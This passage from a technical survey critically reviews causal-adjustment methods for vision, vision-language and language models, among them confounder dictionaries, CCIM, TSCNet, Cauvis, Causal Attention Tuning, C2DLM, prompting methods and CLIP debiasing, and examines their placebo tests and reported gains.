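*Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that DeVLBert and several later designs adapted. To learn better features for image regions, the team trained a network to predict from one object in a picture which other objects surround it. The confounder is the set of other object classes. Three of the four researchers went on to develop CaaM.

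Wang and colleagues take their motivating example from label counts in MS COCO. People rarely appear in photographs of toilets, while sinks often do. Replacing P(z | toilet) with P(z) gives less weight to sinks and more to things like chairs and handbags, which people use, so the estimated probability of a person rises. This calculation uses the actual labels of every image, so it is a real back-door sum, although a sink is probably not a common cause of toilets and people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some dictionary entries may be colliders. They filtered out suspicious training samples with a network that predicts the direction of causation, but this barely changed the results.

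The neural version has 80 entries, one average feature vector for each COCO class, and they stay fixed during training. Its attention query comes from the object whose label the network must predict, so the added vector can carry information about the answer. This is a problem because the training task is supposed to teach the network to infer one object from another.

*DeVLBert* uses confounder dictionaries while pre-training ViLBERT, a vision-language transformer, on 3.04 million captioned web images. One dictionary has 1,600 object classes and another has 156 nouns. Some of its designs give zero weight to the entry for the correct answer, so the model can't take the answer directly from the dictionary. In these data, the probability of a shirt in the image given the word "instrument" is 5.98%, and adjustment lowers it to 3.10%.

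The four DeVLBert designs differ in which vectors play the roles of X and Y. Two of them run the network a second time. Without fine-tuning, the tested versions of these two ranked the right image for a caption first in 25.4% to 30.2% of cases, compared with 31.9% for plain ViLBERT. The best design reached 36.0%, but it is the furthest from the formula because it has no separate x and predicts each token from the weighted dictionary alone. After fine-tuning, it scored 61.6% on retrieval, compared with 58.2% for ViLBERT, and 71.1% on visual question answering, compared with 70.6%.

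The retrieval images come from a different source than the pre-training data, so the test involves a distribution shift. However, the experiments don't include a dictionary with meaningless contents, which would show whether the object classes and nouns caused the gain. The paper's stated goal is useful, less biased representations rather than theoretically correct causal inference.

### A dictionary of scenes

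*Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CCIM, a module that applies the recipe to judging how a person in a photograph feels. (This is not the group that developed CATT.) In EMOTIC, the paper's main dataset, people photographed among trees and grass mostly have positive emotion labels, so a model can learn to infer happiness from vegetation.

To build the dictionary, Yang and colleagues cover the person in each training image and pass the rest to a network trained to recognise places. They cluster the results into 256 groups and store each group's average. The module compares these averages with the emotion model's combined features for person and background, then adds their weighted sum just before the final classifier. It multiplies each attention weight by P(zᵢ), the group's frequency, so if the groups are equally common, the weights add up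 to 1/256 instead of one. W₂ can compensate for the smaller scale, but the sum is no longer an average over contexts.

CCIM improved all four emotion models tested. The measure for EMOTIC is mean average precision (mAP), which scores how well a model ranks images for each of 26 emotions and averages the results. EMOT-Net, a simple model, rose from 27.93 to 30.88, and the stronger EmotiCon rose from 35.28 to 39.13.

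About half of EMOT-Net's gain comes from one emotion, "anticipation", whose score rose from 57.31 to 94.19. The other three models also scored at least 90 on it, while two competing systems scored about 60. Reduced context bias doesn't obviously explain such a large increase in one category. EmotiCon's score for "suffering" fell from 48.05 to 21.52.

All the tests use ordinary splits of the data, so vegetation remains a useful cue for positive emotions. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, argues that CCIM helps more when a dataset is more biased, because the average gain was 3.29 points on EMOTIC and 1.59 on CAER-S, a set of stills from television programmes. But the first gain is in mAP and the second in accuracy, so their sizes aren't comparable.

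### Placebo dictionaries

A placebo dictionary has the same size and attention mechanism as the real one, but its vectors are unrelated to contexts. If a model improves just as much with the placebo, the benefit comes from the extra parameters or the changed training. Visual Commonsense R-CNN and CCIM both test random vectors. They also test the version without attention, which adds the same vector for every image.

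| Test | No dictionary | Random vectors | Real entries, no attention | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Commonsense R-CNN, captioning (CIDEr-D) | 128.6 | 127.5 | 128.9 | 131.6 |
| Visual Commonsense R-CNN, VQA2.0 (accuracy) | 67.4 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| CCIM in EMOT-Net, EMOTIC (mAP) | 27.93 | 26.56 | 30.05 | 30.88 |
| CCIM in EMOT-Net, CAER-S (accuracy) | 74.51 | 73.36 | 75.21 | 75.82 |
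| CCIM in EMOT-Net, GroupWalk (mAP) | 58.33 | 57.45 | 59.83 | 60.74 |
| CCIM in EmotiCon, EMOTIC (mAP) | 35.28 | 35.12 | 38.53 | 39.13 |
| CCIM in EmotiCon, CAER-S (accuracy) | 88.65 | 87.34 | 89.67 | 91.17 |
| CCIM in EmotiCon, GroupWalk (mAP) | 65.58 | 65.62 | 68.75 | 69.31 |

In the "no dictionary" version of Visual Commonsense R-CNN, the features come from a network that also learned to predict surrounding objects, but without the causal step. This is a good control because that training task is useful on its own. Adding the control's features to the standard ones raised the captioning score from 126.0 to 128.6, and the full method added another 3.0 points.

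Random vectors in CCIM's dictionary brought no real benefit in any of the eight tests and usually made results worse. CATT, by contrast, kept part of its gain when its learned dictionary started from random values. The contents of these dictionaries clearly matter. CCIM also did worse with features from a network trained to recognise objects instead of places (28.72 on EMOTIC with EMOT-Net), and when people remained visible in the images used to build the dictionary (29.86).

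In Visual Commonsense R-CNN, the version without attention performed about the same as the control, as one would expect from adding a constant. That version uses the formula's own weights, so nearly all of the benefit came from attention, which isn't part of the formula.

For CCIM, the constant vector kept between 40% and 85% of the gain. A vector that is identical for every image carries no information about the scene, and the classifier's bias terms could have the same effect. Much of CCIM's improvement therefore seems to come from another change the module introduces, such as the additional layer or a different course of training. A constant vector is also a better control here than random entries, which may add noise to features that worked well without them.

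### TSCNet and rare classes

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader placebo test in *Empowering Vision Transformers with Multi-Scale Causal Intervention for Long-Tailed Image Classification*. Their system, TSCNet, deals with long-tailed data, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. A model has few examples of each rare class to learn from, so it may rely on backgrounds or confuse the class with a similar, more common one.

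TSCNet locates the main object in each training image, removes it and keeps the rest as context. It then uses these contexts in two modules:

- The patch-level module picks a context at random, appends its patches to those of the current image and lets the transformer attend to both.
- The feature-level module follows CCIM's recipe of clustering the contexts, storing the averages, attending to them and adding the result.

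The patch-level module is closer to the back-door formula in that it chooses context at random, independently of the image. But the image keeps its own background. The extra patches carry no information about the label, so the network mainly learns to ignore them, much as it would with data augmentation.

A second training stage then balances the classes by creating more images of rare ones. It mixes in the Fourier amplitudes of other images, which changes colour and texture but mostly preserves shapes. The mixing becomes stronger for a class when the model recognises it well and weaker when it does not.

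The placebo test replaced only the feature-level dictionary. It used a vision transformer and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In this version, the most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest.

| Dictionary | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| Random vectors | 82.1% | 93.8% | 70.2% |
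| Zeros | 81.6% | 93.7% | 68.8% |
| Average image features | 82.0% | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| Extracted contexts | 82.8% | 94.2% | 71.3% |

The real dictionary did best, with an overall gain of 1.1 points, but random vectors also gave a gain of 0.4 points. Accuracy on rare classes, which the method was designed to improve, rose by only 0.1 points. The gain was in the common classes, where the placebo dictionaries also helped.

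The result for the dictionary of zeros gives an idea of how noisy these figures are. Unless training changes its entries, this dictionary adds nothing to the features, so it should perform about as well as no dictionary, but its accuracy on rare classes was 2.4 points lower. Yan and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. With the standard test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of a single accuracy near 82% is about 0.4 points, not counting differences between training runs. The 0.7-point advantage of real contexts over random vectors is therefore suggestive at best.

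A repeat of the test appears to use VireoFood-172, a set of food photographs. The heading is again CIFAR-100, but the baseline matches the food data. The placebos scored 80.6% to 81.0%, slightly below the 81.1% without a dictionary, and the real dictionary reached 82.6%. This is better evidence that the contents matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain because 82.6% is also the result for CCIM elsewhere in the paper, and another experiment gives 82.0% for TSCNet's feature-level module.

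Most of TSCNet's benefit for rare classes comes from the balancing stage. On CIFAR-100, the two dictionary modules together raised accuracy on rare classes from 71.2% to 74.8%, and balancing raised it to 81.9%. On the food photographs, the dictionaries added 2.5 points and balancing added 8.3.

### Do the methods help vision transformers less?

Yan and colleagues also argue that earlier causal methods work less well on vision transformers than on convolutional networks. They compared TDE and xERM, which correct a model's scores for the imbalance between classes, on both kinds of network. They tested CCIM and GOAT, the navigation system that combines two kinds of adjustment, only on the transformer. These results are for CIFAR-100 with an imbalance of 100:

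| Network | Method | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 40.4% | 12.8% |
| ResNet50 | TDE | 45.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet50 | xERM | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| Vision transformer | None | 79.5% | 61.3% |
| Vision transformer | TDE | 80.3% | 62.4% |
| Vision transformer | xERM | 79.9% | 61.5% |
| Vision transformer | CCIM | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| Vision transformer | GOAT | 81.9% | 67.1% |

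The transformer had less room to improve, but the methods also removed a smaller share of its errors. TDE removed about 8% of ResNet50's errors and 4% of the transformer's, and xERM removed about 9% and 2%. Yan and colleagues suggest that these methods have more difficulty linking fine details to predictions in a transformer because its features mix information from the whole image.

Pre-training is another possible explanation. The transformer was almost twice as accurate as ResNet50 after a fifth as many passes through the data, presumably because it had already learned from a much larger dataset. The transformer may therefore have had fewer shortcuts left to remove. Comparing it with a ResNet50 that had the same pre-training would separate the two explanations.

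CCIM lowered accuracy on rare classes by 4.6 points, while GOAT raised it by 5.8. CCIM's dictionary may be the cause, since it summarises the training set. At this imbalance, the most common class has 500 images and the rarest has five, so common classes supply most of the contexts, and five images are hardly enough to form their own cluster. On more balanced data, CCIM had little effect on rare classes. At an imbalance of 50, their accuracy was 71.1%, almost the same as without CCIM, and at 10 it was slightly higher than without it.

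### Are small singular values spurious?

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* gives a different argument for treating attention as back-door adjustment. Its method, Cauvis, adds trainable vectors called prompts to a frozen image network and connects them to the image features by cross-attention. The prompts serve as the dictionary, but they initially contain nothing from the training images.

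The argument uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. The paper assumes that causal features produce a few large patterns in the attention matrix and spurious correlations produce many small ones. Removing the small patterns would then leave only the causal effect, which the paper equates with the back-door sum.

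But singular values only rank patterns by size, and a strong confounder can produce a large one. Suppose a model that relies heavily on scenery has one prompt for ground and one for wings. It gives them these weights for a bear and a bird:

| | Ground | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Bear, original weights | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bird, original weights | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Bear, largest pattern only | 0.87 | 0.21 |
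| Bird, largest pattern only | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The singular values are 1.17 and 0.17. Keeping only the pattern with the larger value preserves the attention to the ground but removes the useful difference, so the bear now gets slightly more weight on wings than the bird does.

An experiment in the same paper tested a spurious colour cue, using training sets in which 75% to 90% of trucks were white and buses were mostly other colours. As the share of white trucks rose, accuracy on trucks in a similarly biased test increased by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks in an unbiased test fell by 21%. Nothing suggests that a colour cue this useful in training would be among the smallest patterns.

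The derivation's second problem is that an appendix interprets the attention weights as P(z | X), which leads back to the ordinary prediction P(Y | X). The appendix notes that the result would match the back-door sum if the confounder were independent of X, but then there would be no confounding to remove. *Bridge*, a related detection method, also learns a small set of basic patterns but describes this as front-door adjustment, so the low-rank structure alone evidently doesn't determine which causal formula applies.

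The paper describes penalising the small patterns during training, but according to an appendix, all learning comes from the standard task loss. No experiment compares attention with and without these patterns, so the detection results can't confirm the argument.

### Detection in bad weather

Cauvis was trained only on street scenes from clear days and tested in four other conditions. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) for detecting seven kinds of vehicles and road users. The middle column gives scores for the detector with DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, but no prompts.

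| Condition | Standard detector | With DINOv2 | With DINOv2 and Cauvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (as in training) | 54.5 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| Foggy day | 35.2 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| Rain at dusk | 29.8 | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| Rain at night | 14.1 | 42.1 | 47.6 |
| Clear night | 37.4 | 54.8 | 61.2 |

These improvements under a real distribution shift are large, but most of the gain comes from DINOv2. Cauvis added 6.8 points on clear days and between 5.5 and 7.6 in the other conditions. Its gain was no larger overall under shift, as with GOAT in unseen buildings, so it looks more like a general improvement than the removal of spurious correlations.

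Results with a second detector, Faster R-CNN, were closer to what the causal account predicts. When the detector already used DINOv2, adding Cauvis lowered the detector's score on clear days from 72.6 to 72.2 but raised it by 0.7 to 2.9 points in the four other conditions.

Prompting methods without a causal derivation did nearly as well as Cauvis. Averaged over all five conditions, Cauvis scored 60.7 with DINOv2, compared with 59.7 for SPT-Deep and 59.2 for EVP. EVP was slightly better than Cauvis in rain at night. The frozen network without prompts averaged 57.5 in this comparison but 54.3 in the experiment that removed parts of Cauvis, so the benefit of the full method is either 3.2 or 6.4 points, depending on the baseline.

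The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one spurious cue, the colour of trucks and buses, and did not measure others such as background texture or lighting. *VFM4SDG* (2026) questions whether such cues are the main problem in bad weather, because most of the loss in its experiments came from objects that the detector missed entirely. A colour shortcut would more easily explain why a detector calls a white bus a truck than why it misses the bus in fog.

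## Can language models be trained to attend to causes?

The vision designs have to infer from the training images which features are misleading. Causal Attention Tuning (CAT), a method for fine-tuning language models (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem by using a second language model to mark which words in the training texts are causes. It then adds a loss that penalises the model being tuned for giving too little attention to the marked words.

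### From marked words to a training loss

CAT has four steps:

1. People write a few marked examples for each kind of task. One example asks how far it is to the end of a cave that is 762 feet deep for someone already at 659 feet. The marks link the answer, 103, to "659 feet" and "762 feet".
2. An assistant model, ChatGLM-4-air, receives these examples together with each training question and its answer. It lists the important words and, for each one, the earlier words it depends on.
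3. A program turns the lists into a matrix of zeros and ones with a row and a column for every token. A 1 means that the row's token depends on the column's token. Each row then moves up by one position, because a language model predicts a token from the position before it.
4. During fine-tuning, CAT averages the model's attention weights over all layers and heads and compares the result with the matrix.

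For each row i that contains marks, let Cᵢ be the average attention to the marked tokens and Nᵢ the average attention to the other tokens. The added loss is

L_attn = Σᵢ max(0, α − Cᵢ / Nᵢ)

A row adds nothing to this loss if its causal tokens receive at least α times the average attention that the other tokens receive. CAT multiplies the loss by a factor γ and adds it to the usual next-token prediction loss. The factor shrinks by about 63% with each pass through the data, so the attention loss has the most weight early in training.

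Suppose a model is about to write its answer and can attend to ten tokens. Language models often give much of their attention to a token with little meaning, called an attention sink. In this example, the sink receives 0.80 of the attention, two causal tokens receive 0.02 each, and the other seven share 0.16. Then C is 0.02, N is 0.96 / 8 = 0.12, and C / N is about 0.17. With α = 0.2, the loss is about 0.03, and it falls to zero once each causal token receives about 0.024.

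Han and colleagues mostly set α between 0.05 and 0.35, so the causal tokens may still receive less attention than the average for the other tokens. The loss sets a minimum for attention to the causal tokens but does not specifically reduce attention to misleading words. In the example, the model could take the extra attention from the sink and leave the weight on a misleading word unchanged.

Accuracy on both kinds of test first rose with α and then fell. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to a conflict with the attention patterns learned in pre-training. In the example, α = 1 would require attention of 0.10 on each causal token, five times the original amount. Because the loss applies to the average over all heads, it also affects heads that have other functions, such as tracking grammar.

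The marks are "causal" only in a loose sense, because they show what a person would need to read to solve the problem rather than cause and effect in the world. In the multiple-choice example that Han and colleagues give the assistant, the marks link the answer "B" to all four options, including the wrong ones.

### The Spurious Token Game

Han and colleagues created the Spurious Token Game to test whether a model uses the right words. Each question in the easier version lists eight numbers about a person and asks whether the person's cancer risk is high or low. Under an invented rule, the risk is high if 1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise is at least 7.2.

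Three of the other numbers are spurious. In the training data, "yellow fingers" is 1.5 times smoking, "clothing size" equals weight, and "hormones" is half of exercise, each rounded down. The last two numbers, for room size and a gene, are irrelevant. In the shifted test, all eight numbers vary independently.

The small, medium and large training sets contain 400, 800 and 1,600 questions. A separate hard set has 3,000 training questions with more variables, and its answers are numbers from 0 to 100. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, then with CAT. "Full" means training changed all the model's parameters, while LoRA trains only a small set of added ones.

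| Model and test | Small | Medium | Large | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, full, in-distribution | 62.25 → 73.50% | 89.50 → 93.50% | 95.50 → 95.75% | 32.20 → 37.10% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, full, shifted | 53.50 → 63.75% | 60.75 → 66.25% | 65.25 → 77.00% | 4.10 → 6.10% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA, in-distribution | 62.75 → 81.50% | 83.50 → 86.75% | 96.00 → 96.00% | 31.90 → 35.70% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA, shifted | 59.25 → 65.50% | 56.75 → 63.50% | 61.50 → 69.50% | 5.90 → 9.30% |
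| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full, in-distribution | 55.00 → 74.00% | 94.50 → 94.50% | 95.50 → 95.75% | 56.60 → 62.50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full, shifted | 53.50 → 62.50% | 79.00 → 79.00% | 79.75 → 83.25% | 25.40 → 55.90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA, in-distribution | 81.50 → 82.00% | 93.25 → 90.50% | 95.75 → 95.75% | 51.50 → 53.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA, shifted | 78.50 → 78.50% | 82.00 → 88.00% | 82.00 → 84.25% | 38.70 → 46.10% |
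| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA, in-distribution | 90.50 → 94.00% | 93.25 → 93.50% | 96.00 → 96.75% | 57.80 → 61.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA, shifted | 86.25 → 89.00% | 64.50 → 90.50% | 88.25 → 89.25% | 49.60 → 58.50% |

On average, CAT added 3.95 points on the in-distribution test and 7.56 on the shifted test. A method that reduces reliance on spurious cues should help more under shift. But more than a third of the shifted gain comes from two of the 20 comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B on the medium set (64.5% to 90.5%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B on the hard set (25.4% to 55.9%). The average gain across the other 18 was 5.3 points.

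The Llama result depends on an unusually weak baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.25% under distribution shift with 400 training questions and 88.25% with 1,600, but only 64.5% with 800. Han and colleagues interpret this drop as instability caused by spurious correlations. They used a single random seed, so it could also have been an unlucky run. However, TinyLlama with LoRA also did slightly worse with 800 questions than with 400.

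CAT made no difference under shift for fully fine-tuned Qwen on the medium set or for Qwen with LoRA on the small set. It lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.75 points for Qwen with LoRA on the medium set. Marking the causes did little for TinyLlama, which apparently couldn't learn the rule and remained below 10% on the shifted hard test.

The choice of α may also have favoured CAT. For the three easier sets, Han and colleagues searched over values of α, a setting that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. They list no validation set for the game. If they chose α by test accuracy, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

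### Being told the causes

The game shows why it matters that CAT receives the causes from outside. Weight and clothing size are identical in every training example, so no method could tell from these data which one affects the risk. Yellow fingers is as informative as smoking, because each smoking value from 1 to 10 gives a different yellow-fingers value. This is an extreme case of the problem that Lin and colleagues identified for methods that infer their own environments.

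Unlike CaaM and CATT, CAT doesn't have to infer which features to use, and its loss contains no adjustment formula. Its success in the game is therefore evidence that a model can use correct causal information, but not that an attention layer can find it.

On the small set, CAT also raised TinyLlama's in-distribution accuracy by 11 to 19 points. Avoiding spurious numbers should not raise in-distribution accuracy, so the marks seem to help in another way too. They may have helped the model ignore room size and the gene, which is hard to learn to do from 400 examples.

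Han and colleagues also tried CAT on five ordinary datasets, four of arithmetic word problems and one of school science questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.56 points but fell in three of 35 comparisons, with the largest drop, 1.94 points, for Qwen with LoRA on ASDiv, a set of word problems. CAT added an average of 1.8 points when a model was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 1.2 when it was trained on GSM8K and tested on other arithmetic datasets. If CAT helped mainly by removing dataset-specific shortcuts, one would expect a larger gain on the other datasets.

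Some of these gains depend heavily on choosing a good α. Han and colleagues also report averages over six values of α for MAWPS, another set of word problems. Those averages are 2.9 and 3.4 points above ordinary training with full fine-tuning, but only 0.04 to 0.45 points above it with LoRA.

### What if the annotator is wrong?

If the assistant marked yellow fingers instead of smoking, CAT would push the model towards the shortcut. Accuracy on the in-distribution test could stay just as high, because the two numbers are equally informative there, and only a shifted test would reveal the mistake. This error is plausible because the assistant also learned from text in which causes appear together with the things that correlate with them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could introduce biases that are not in the training data. They also warn that people could deliberately use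 the method to introduce bias, for example by downplaying the effects of belonging to a marginalised group.

As an annotator on MAWPS, GPT-4o did slightly better than ChatGLM-4-air in three of five settings and slightly worse in the other two, although it cost about $18 per million tokens, compared with $0.14. This suggests that a cheap annotator is good enough for simple arithmetic, where the relevant words are mostly numbers. The comparison doesn't show what happens when the annotator marks the wrong words.

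In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. They trained two older language models, BERT and DeBERTa, to classify sentiment, hate speech and political stance. One version of the training directed attention to words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. Another directed it to the same number of random words, chosen where possible from those nobody had highlighted. The random words often helped about as much as the highlighted ones.

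This is probably because any extra demand on attention makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. When Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels, leaving no real pattern to learn, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Directing attention to either kind of word hindered overfitting. Attention training also helped most with small training sets, as CAT did in the game. Han and colleagues did not test random marks, so some of CAT's gain may also come from reduced memorisation.

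But human-highlighted words did better than random ones against a strong spurious correlation. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them, so that positive reviews contained exclamation marks and negative ones contained question marks. They reversed this link in a shifted test. Human highlights reduced the models' sensitivity to the punctuation more than random words did, which supports the view that correct marks can counteract a shortcut. However, the random words never included the altered punctuation, so the experiment does not test what happens when an annotator marks the shortcut itself. The words' influence on the predictions also did not change in the same way as the attention they received, which raises the question of whether attention weights reflect what a model uses.

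Guidance that looks sensible to people can also lower accuracy, especially in specialised fields. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality*, trace this to two biases. One comes from how common each label is in the dataset. The other arises because some words occur with many labels and others with only one. For instance, if a drug name appears only in records of one disease, a model could predict the diagnosis from that name alone.

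Wu and colleagues' method, Debiased Attention Supervision, applies a back-door adjustment for the label distribution and subtracts each word's direct effect on the prediction. Unlike CAT, it uses causal inference to correct the attention guidance itself. They report higher accuracy and more coherent attention on medical and legal texts. More coherent attention weights are easier for people to interpret, but they are weaker evidence of reduced bias than good results on test data from a shifted distribution would be.

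### Guiding a diffusion language model

CAT works within causal masking, which lets each word attend only to earlier words. This is awkward when a text gives the effect before the cause, as in "The ground is slippery today because it rained". Diffusion language models start with masked text and fill in words in any order, with attention in both directions. *C2DLM* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea behind CAT to one such model, LLaDA-8B.

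A teacher model, GLM-4.5, extracts concepts from a worked solution and draws arrows from causes to effects. A concept can be a number, a phrase or a whole sentence. C2DLM encourages attention from an effect to its causes, as CAT does, but also penalises attention in the opposite direction.

C2DLM also adjusts its measure of attention, multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. It does this because attention sinks typically have large weights but short value vectors, so they contribute little to the output. With this correction, Han and colleagues could require the causes to receive three to five times the average attention of neutral tokens.

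C2DLM outperformed ordinary fine-tuning only with this correction. Average accuracy on three reasoning datasets was 65.9% with C2DLM, 64.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 61.3% when C2DLM used raw attention weights. Without a schedule that gradually increased and then reduced the strength of the guidance, C2DLM averaged 63.0%, also below ordinary fine-tuning.

On the Spurious Token Game, C2DLM improved LLaDA in every test:

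| Test | Small | Medium | Large | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 86.50 → 88.00% | 85.75 → 93.00% | 88.25 → 93.50% | 24.80 → 35.20% |
| Shifted | 81.25 → 88.50% | 83.00 → 95.00% | 83.25 → 92.25% | 25.60 → 32.40% |

The average gain was 7.43 points and was again larger under shift (8.8) than in distribution (6.1). Compared with Llama-3.1-8B trained with CAT, C2DLM did better on the shifted medium and large sets, about equally well on the small set, and much worse on the hard set (32.4% versus 58.5%).

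C2DLM helped most when data were scarce. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 87.9% with 200 training examples, but only from 92.1% to 93.0% with 5,000. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the average rose from 61.0% to 62.3% after training on 686 annotated solutions. Two people checked a sample of 50 annotations. Two of the 50 had no usable graph, and the checkers rated the causal links in the rest 93.4% accurate.

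In another experiment, models had to compute a final number through a chain of invented formulas. C2DLM raised accuracy from 38.6% to 50.6% and trained about 3.2 times as fast. But LLaDA reached 57.6% when it trained on the final answers alone. The causal guidance therefore recovered only part of the accuracy that LLaDA lost by training on the written steps as well.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

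Front-door prompting uses the model's written reasoning as the mediator between question and answer, and leaves the model's attention and parameters unchanged. The simplified formulas of the two prompting methods described earlier do not correct for hidden bias, so any improvement must come from how the methods work in practice.

ACPS, the 2026 method by Li and colleagues, prompts a model for nine short reasoning sketches and sorts them into four groups by meaning. It takes one sketch from each group and finds two worked examples that resemble it, each with a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning. The model answers three times with each of the four resulting prompts. ACPS then chooses the final answer by a vote among the 12 answers, weighting each group's answers by the group's share of the nine sketches.

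This weighting can't by itself counteract a common bias. If six of the nine sketches contain the same biased reasoning and fall into one group, that group gets two thirds of the vote.

The table compares ACPS on GPT-3.5-turbo with a majority vote over ordinary reasoning chains and with Causal Prompting, an earlier front-door method. The figures are accuracies, except for HotpotQA, where they are exact matches with the reference answer.

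| Method | GSM8K (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA (several documents) | Symmetric FEVER (fact-checking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.0% | 67.3% | 54.7% | 54.6% |
| Causal Prompting | 84.2% | 78.0% | 57.1% | 77.1% |
| ACPS | 81.5% | 74.9% | 61.3% | 79.5% |
| ACPS, random worked examples | 81.3% | 73.9% | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| ACPS, no weighting | 78.6% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 71.4% |

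Symmetric FEVER is the most relevant of these tests because it pairs claims with both supporting and refuting evidence, so a model can't succeed by judging the wording of the claim alone. ACPS beat the majority vote there by 25 points, and 17 of those remained without the weighting, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the estimated causal effect. That part of the gain plausibly comes from the worked examples, which show the model both good and bad reasoning.

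CFD-Prompting, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, is for questions that come with documents. It replaces important names and other entities in the documents and asks the model to reason again. An answer scores highly if the reasoning stays similar but the conclusion changes with the documents. This is a sensible way to detect memorised answers, because it favours answers the model took from the documents over ones it would have given anyway. But the score measures how easily the answer changes, whereas the formula calls for the answer's probability.

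Across four question-answering datasets, CFD-Prompting gave exactly the right answer in 40.6% of cases with LLaMA-3, compared with 37.9% for Causal Prompting and 36.3% for a majority vote. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 48.4%, 46.3% and 45.3%, respectively. Both prompting studies used models that are now several generations old, so it is uncertain how much current models would benefit.

Both groups also tested their methods with irrelevant text in the documents. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 62.3% with CFD-Prompting and from 60.9% to 56.7% with the majority vote. On HotpotQA, ACPS remained more accurate than Causal Prompting but lost slightly more accuracy, falling from 61.3% to 37.7%, compared with a fall from 57.1% to 34.6% for Causal Prompting. These tests measure resistance to distraction but, unlike the Spurious Token Game, don't reverse a correlation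 that the model learned in training.

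## How are these ideas applied to current vision-language models?

CATT and the confounder dictionaries depend on a training set that researchers can cluster and average. Current vision-language models learn from much larger collections, which developers don't always publish. In *CABIN* (2025), Pang, Qiao and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. CLIP's training data are unpublished, so they used 10 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection.

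Researchers therefore adjust these models later. Some do this while fine-tuning on a smaller dataset. Others change the model's attention or vectors while it produces an answer, without changing its parameters. In both cases, researchers cannot compute the averages over the original training data that the adjustment formulas include.

Making models larger does not reliably fix spurious correlations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models from 16 families. Increasing model size helped less on datasets with more complex biases, and the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did.

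### Removing gender from an image's vector

CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding (a vector) with the embeddings of descriptions such as "a photo of a nurse". In Pang and colleagues' causal graph, a sensitive attribute (gender, race or age) is a confounder because it influences both the image and the prediction. They propose a back-door adjustment for it.

CABIN first looks for the part of the embedding that represents the attribute. It trains a small network on the LAION pairs to turn a text embedding into the matching image embedding, then gives the network two texts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". The difference between the two outputs is a gender direction, and CABIN subtracts the component of each image embedding that lies along it. If the first coordinate represented gender, the embedding (0.6,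 0.8) would become (0, 0.8).

The back-door step should then average the predictions over the values of the attribute, but the formula for these predictions does not include the attribute. If CLIP gives "nurse" a probability of 0.7 after the subtraction, the average for a dataset with equal numbers of men and women is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. The averaging changes nothing, so the whole effect must come from the subtraction.

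Back-door adjustment is meant for cases where the image and the attribute are correlated, such as the wing-like shape and the ground in the earlier example. Pang and colleagues are therefore wrong to justify the subtraction by saying that the adjustment requires the two to be independent.

The CABIN evaluation measured bias as skew, the logarithm of the ratio between each group's share of a dataset and its share of CLIP's high-confidence predictions. Zero skew means balance. On FACET, a fairness benchmark, CABIN reduced the largest gender skew from 0.36 to 0.15 for the ResNet50 version of CLIP. DeAR and SFID, two debiasing methods without a causal derivation, reduced it to 0.19 and 0.22. With CABIN, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.88% to 51.65%.

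Skew counts confident predictions whether or not they are correct, and none of the datasets reverses a link between an attribute and a label. The tests therefore measure balance between groups rather than accuracy under a deliberate distribution shift. Pang and colleagues did not test CABIN without the back-door step, although their formula implies that removing this step would not change the results.

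Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026), in *BiPrompt*, did test CLIP under such a shift. Their method separates each image into foreground and background, then adjusts a few parameters at test time to make the prediction depend on the foreground. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 40.0% to 66.6%. SEraser, the earlier method that BiPrompt builds on, had reached 65.3%. A separate segmentation model identified the background for both, so neither method needed to detect the confounder itself. Gupta and colleagues did not test the parts of BiPrompt separately.

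### Balancing attention to image and text

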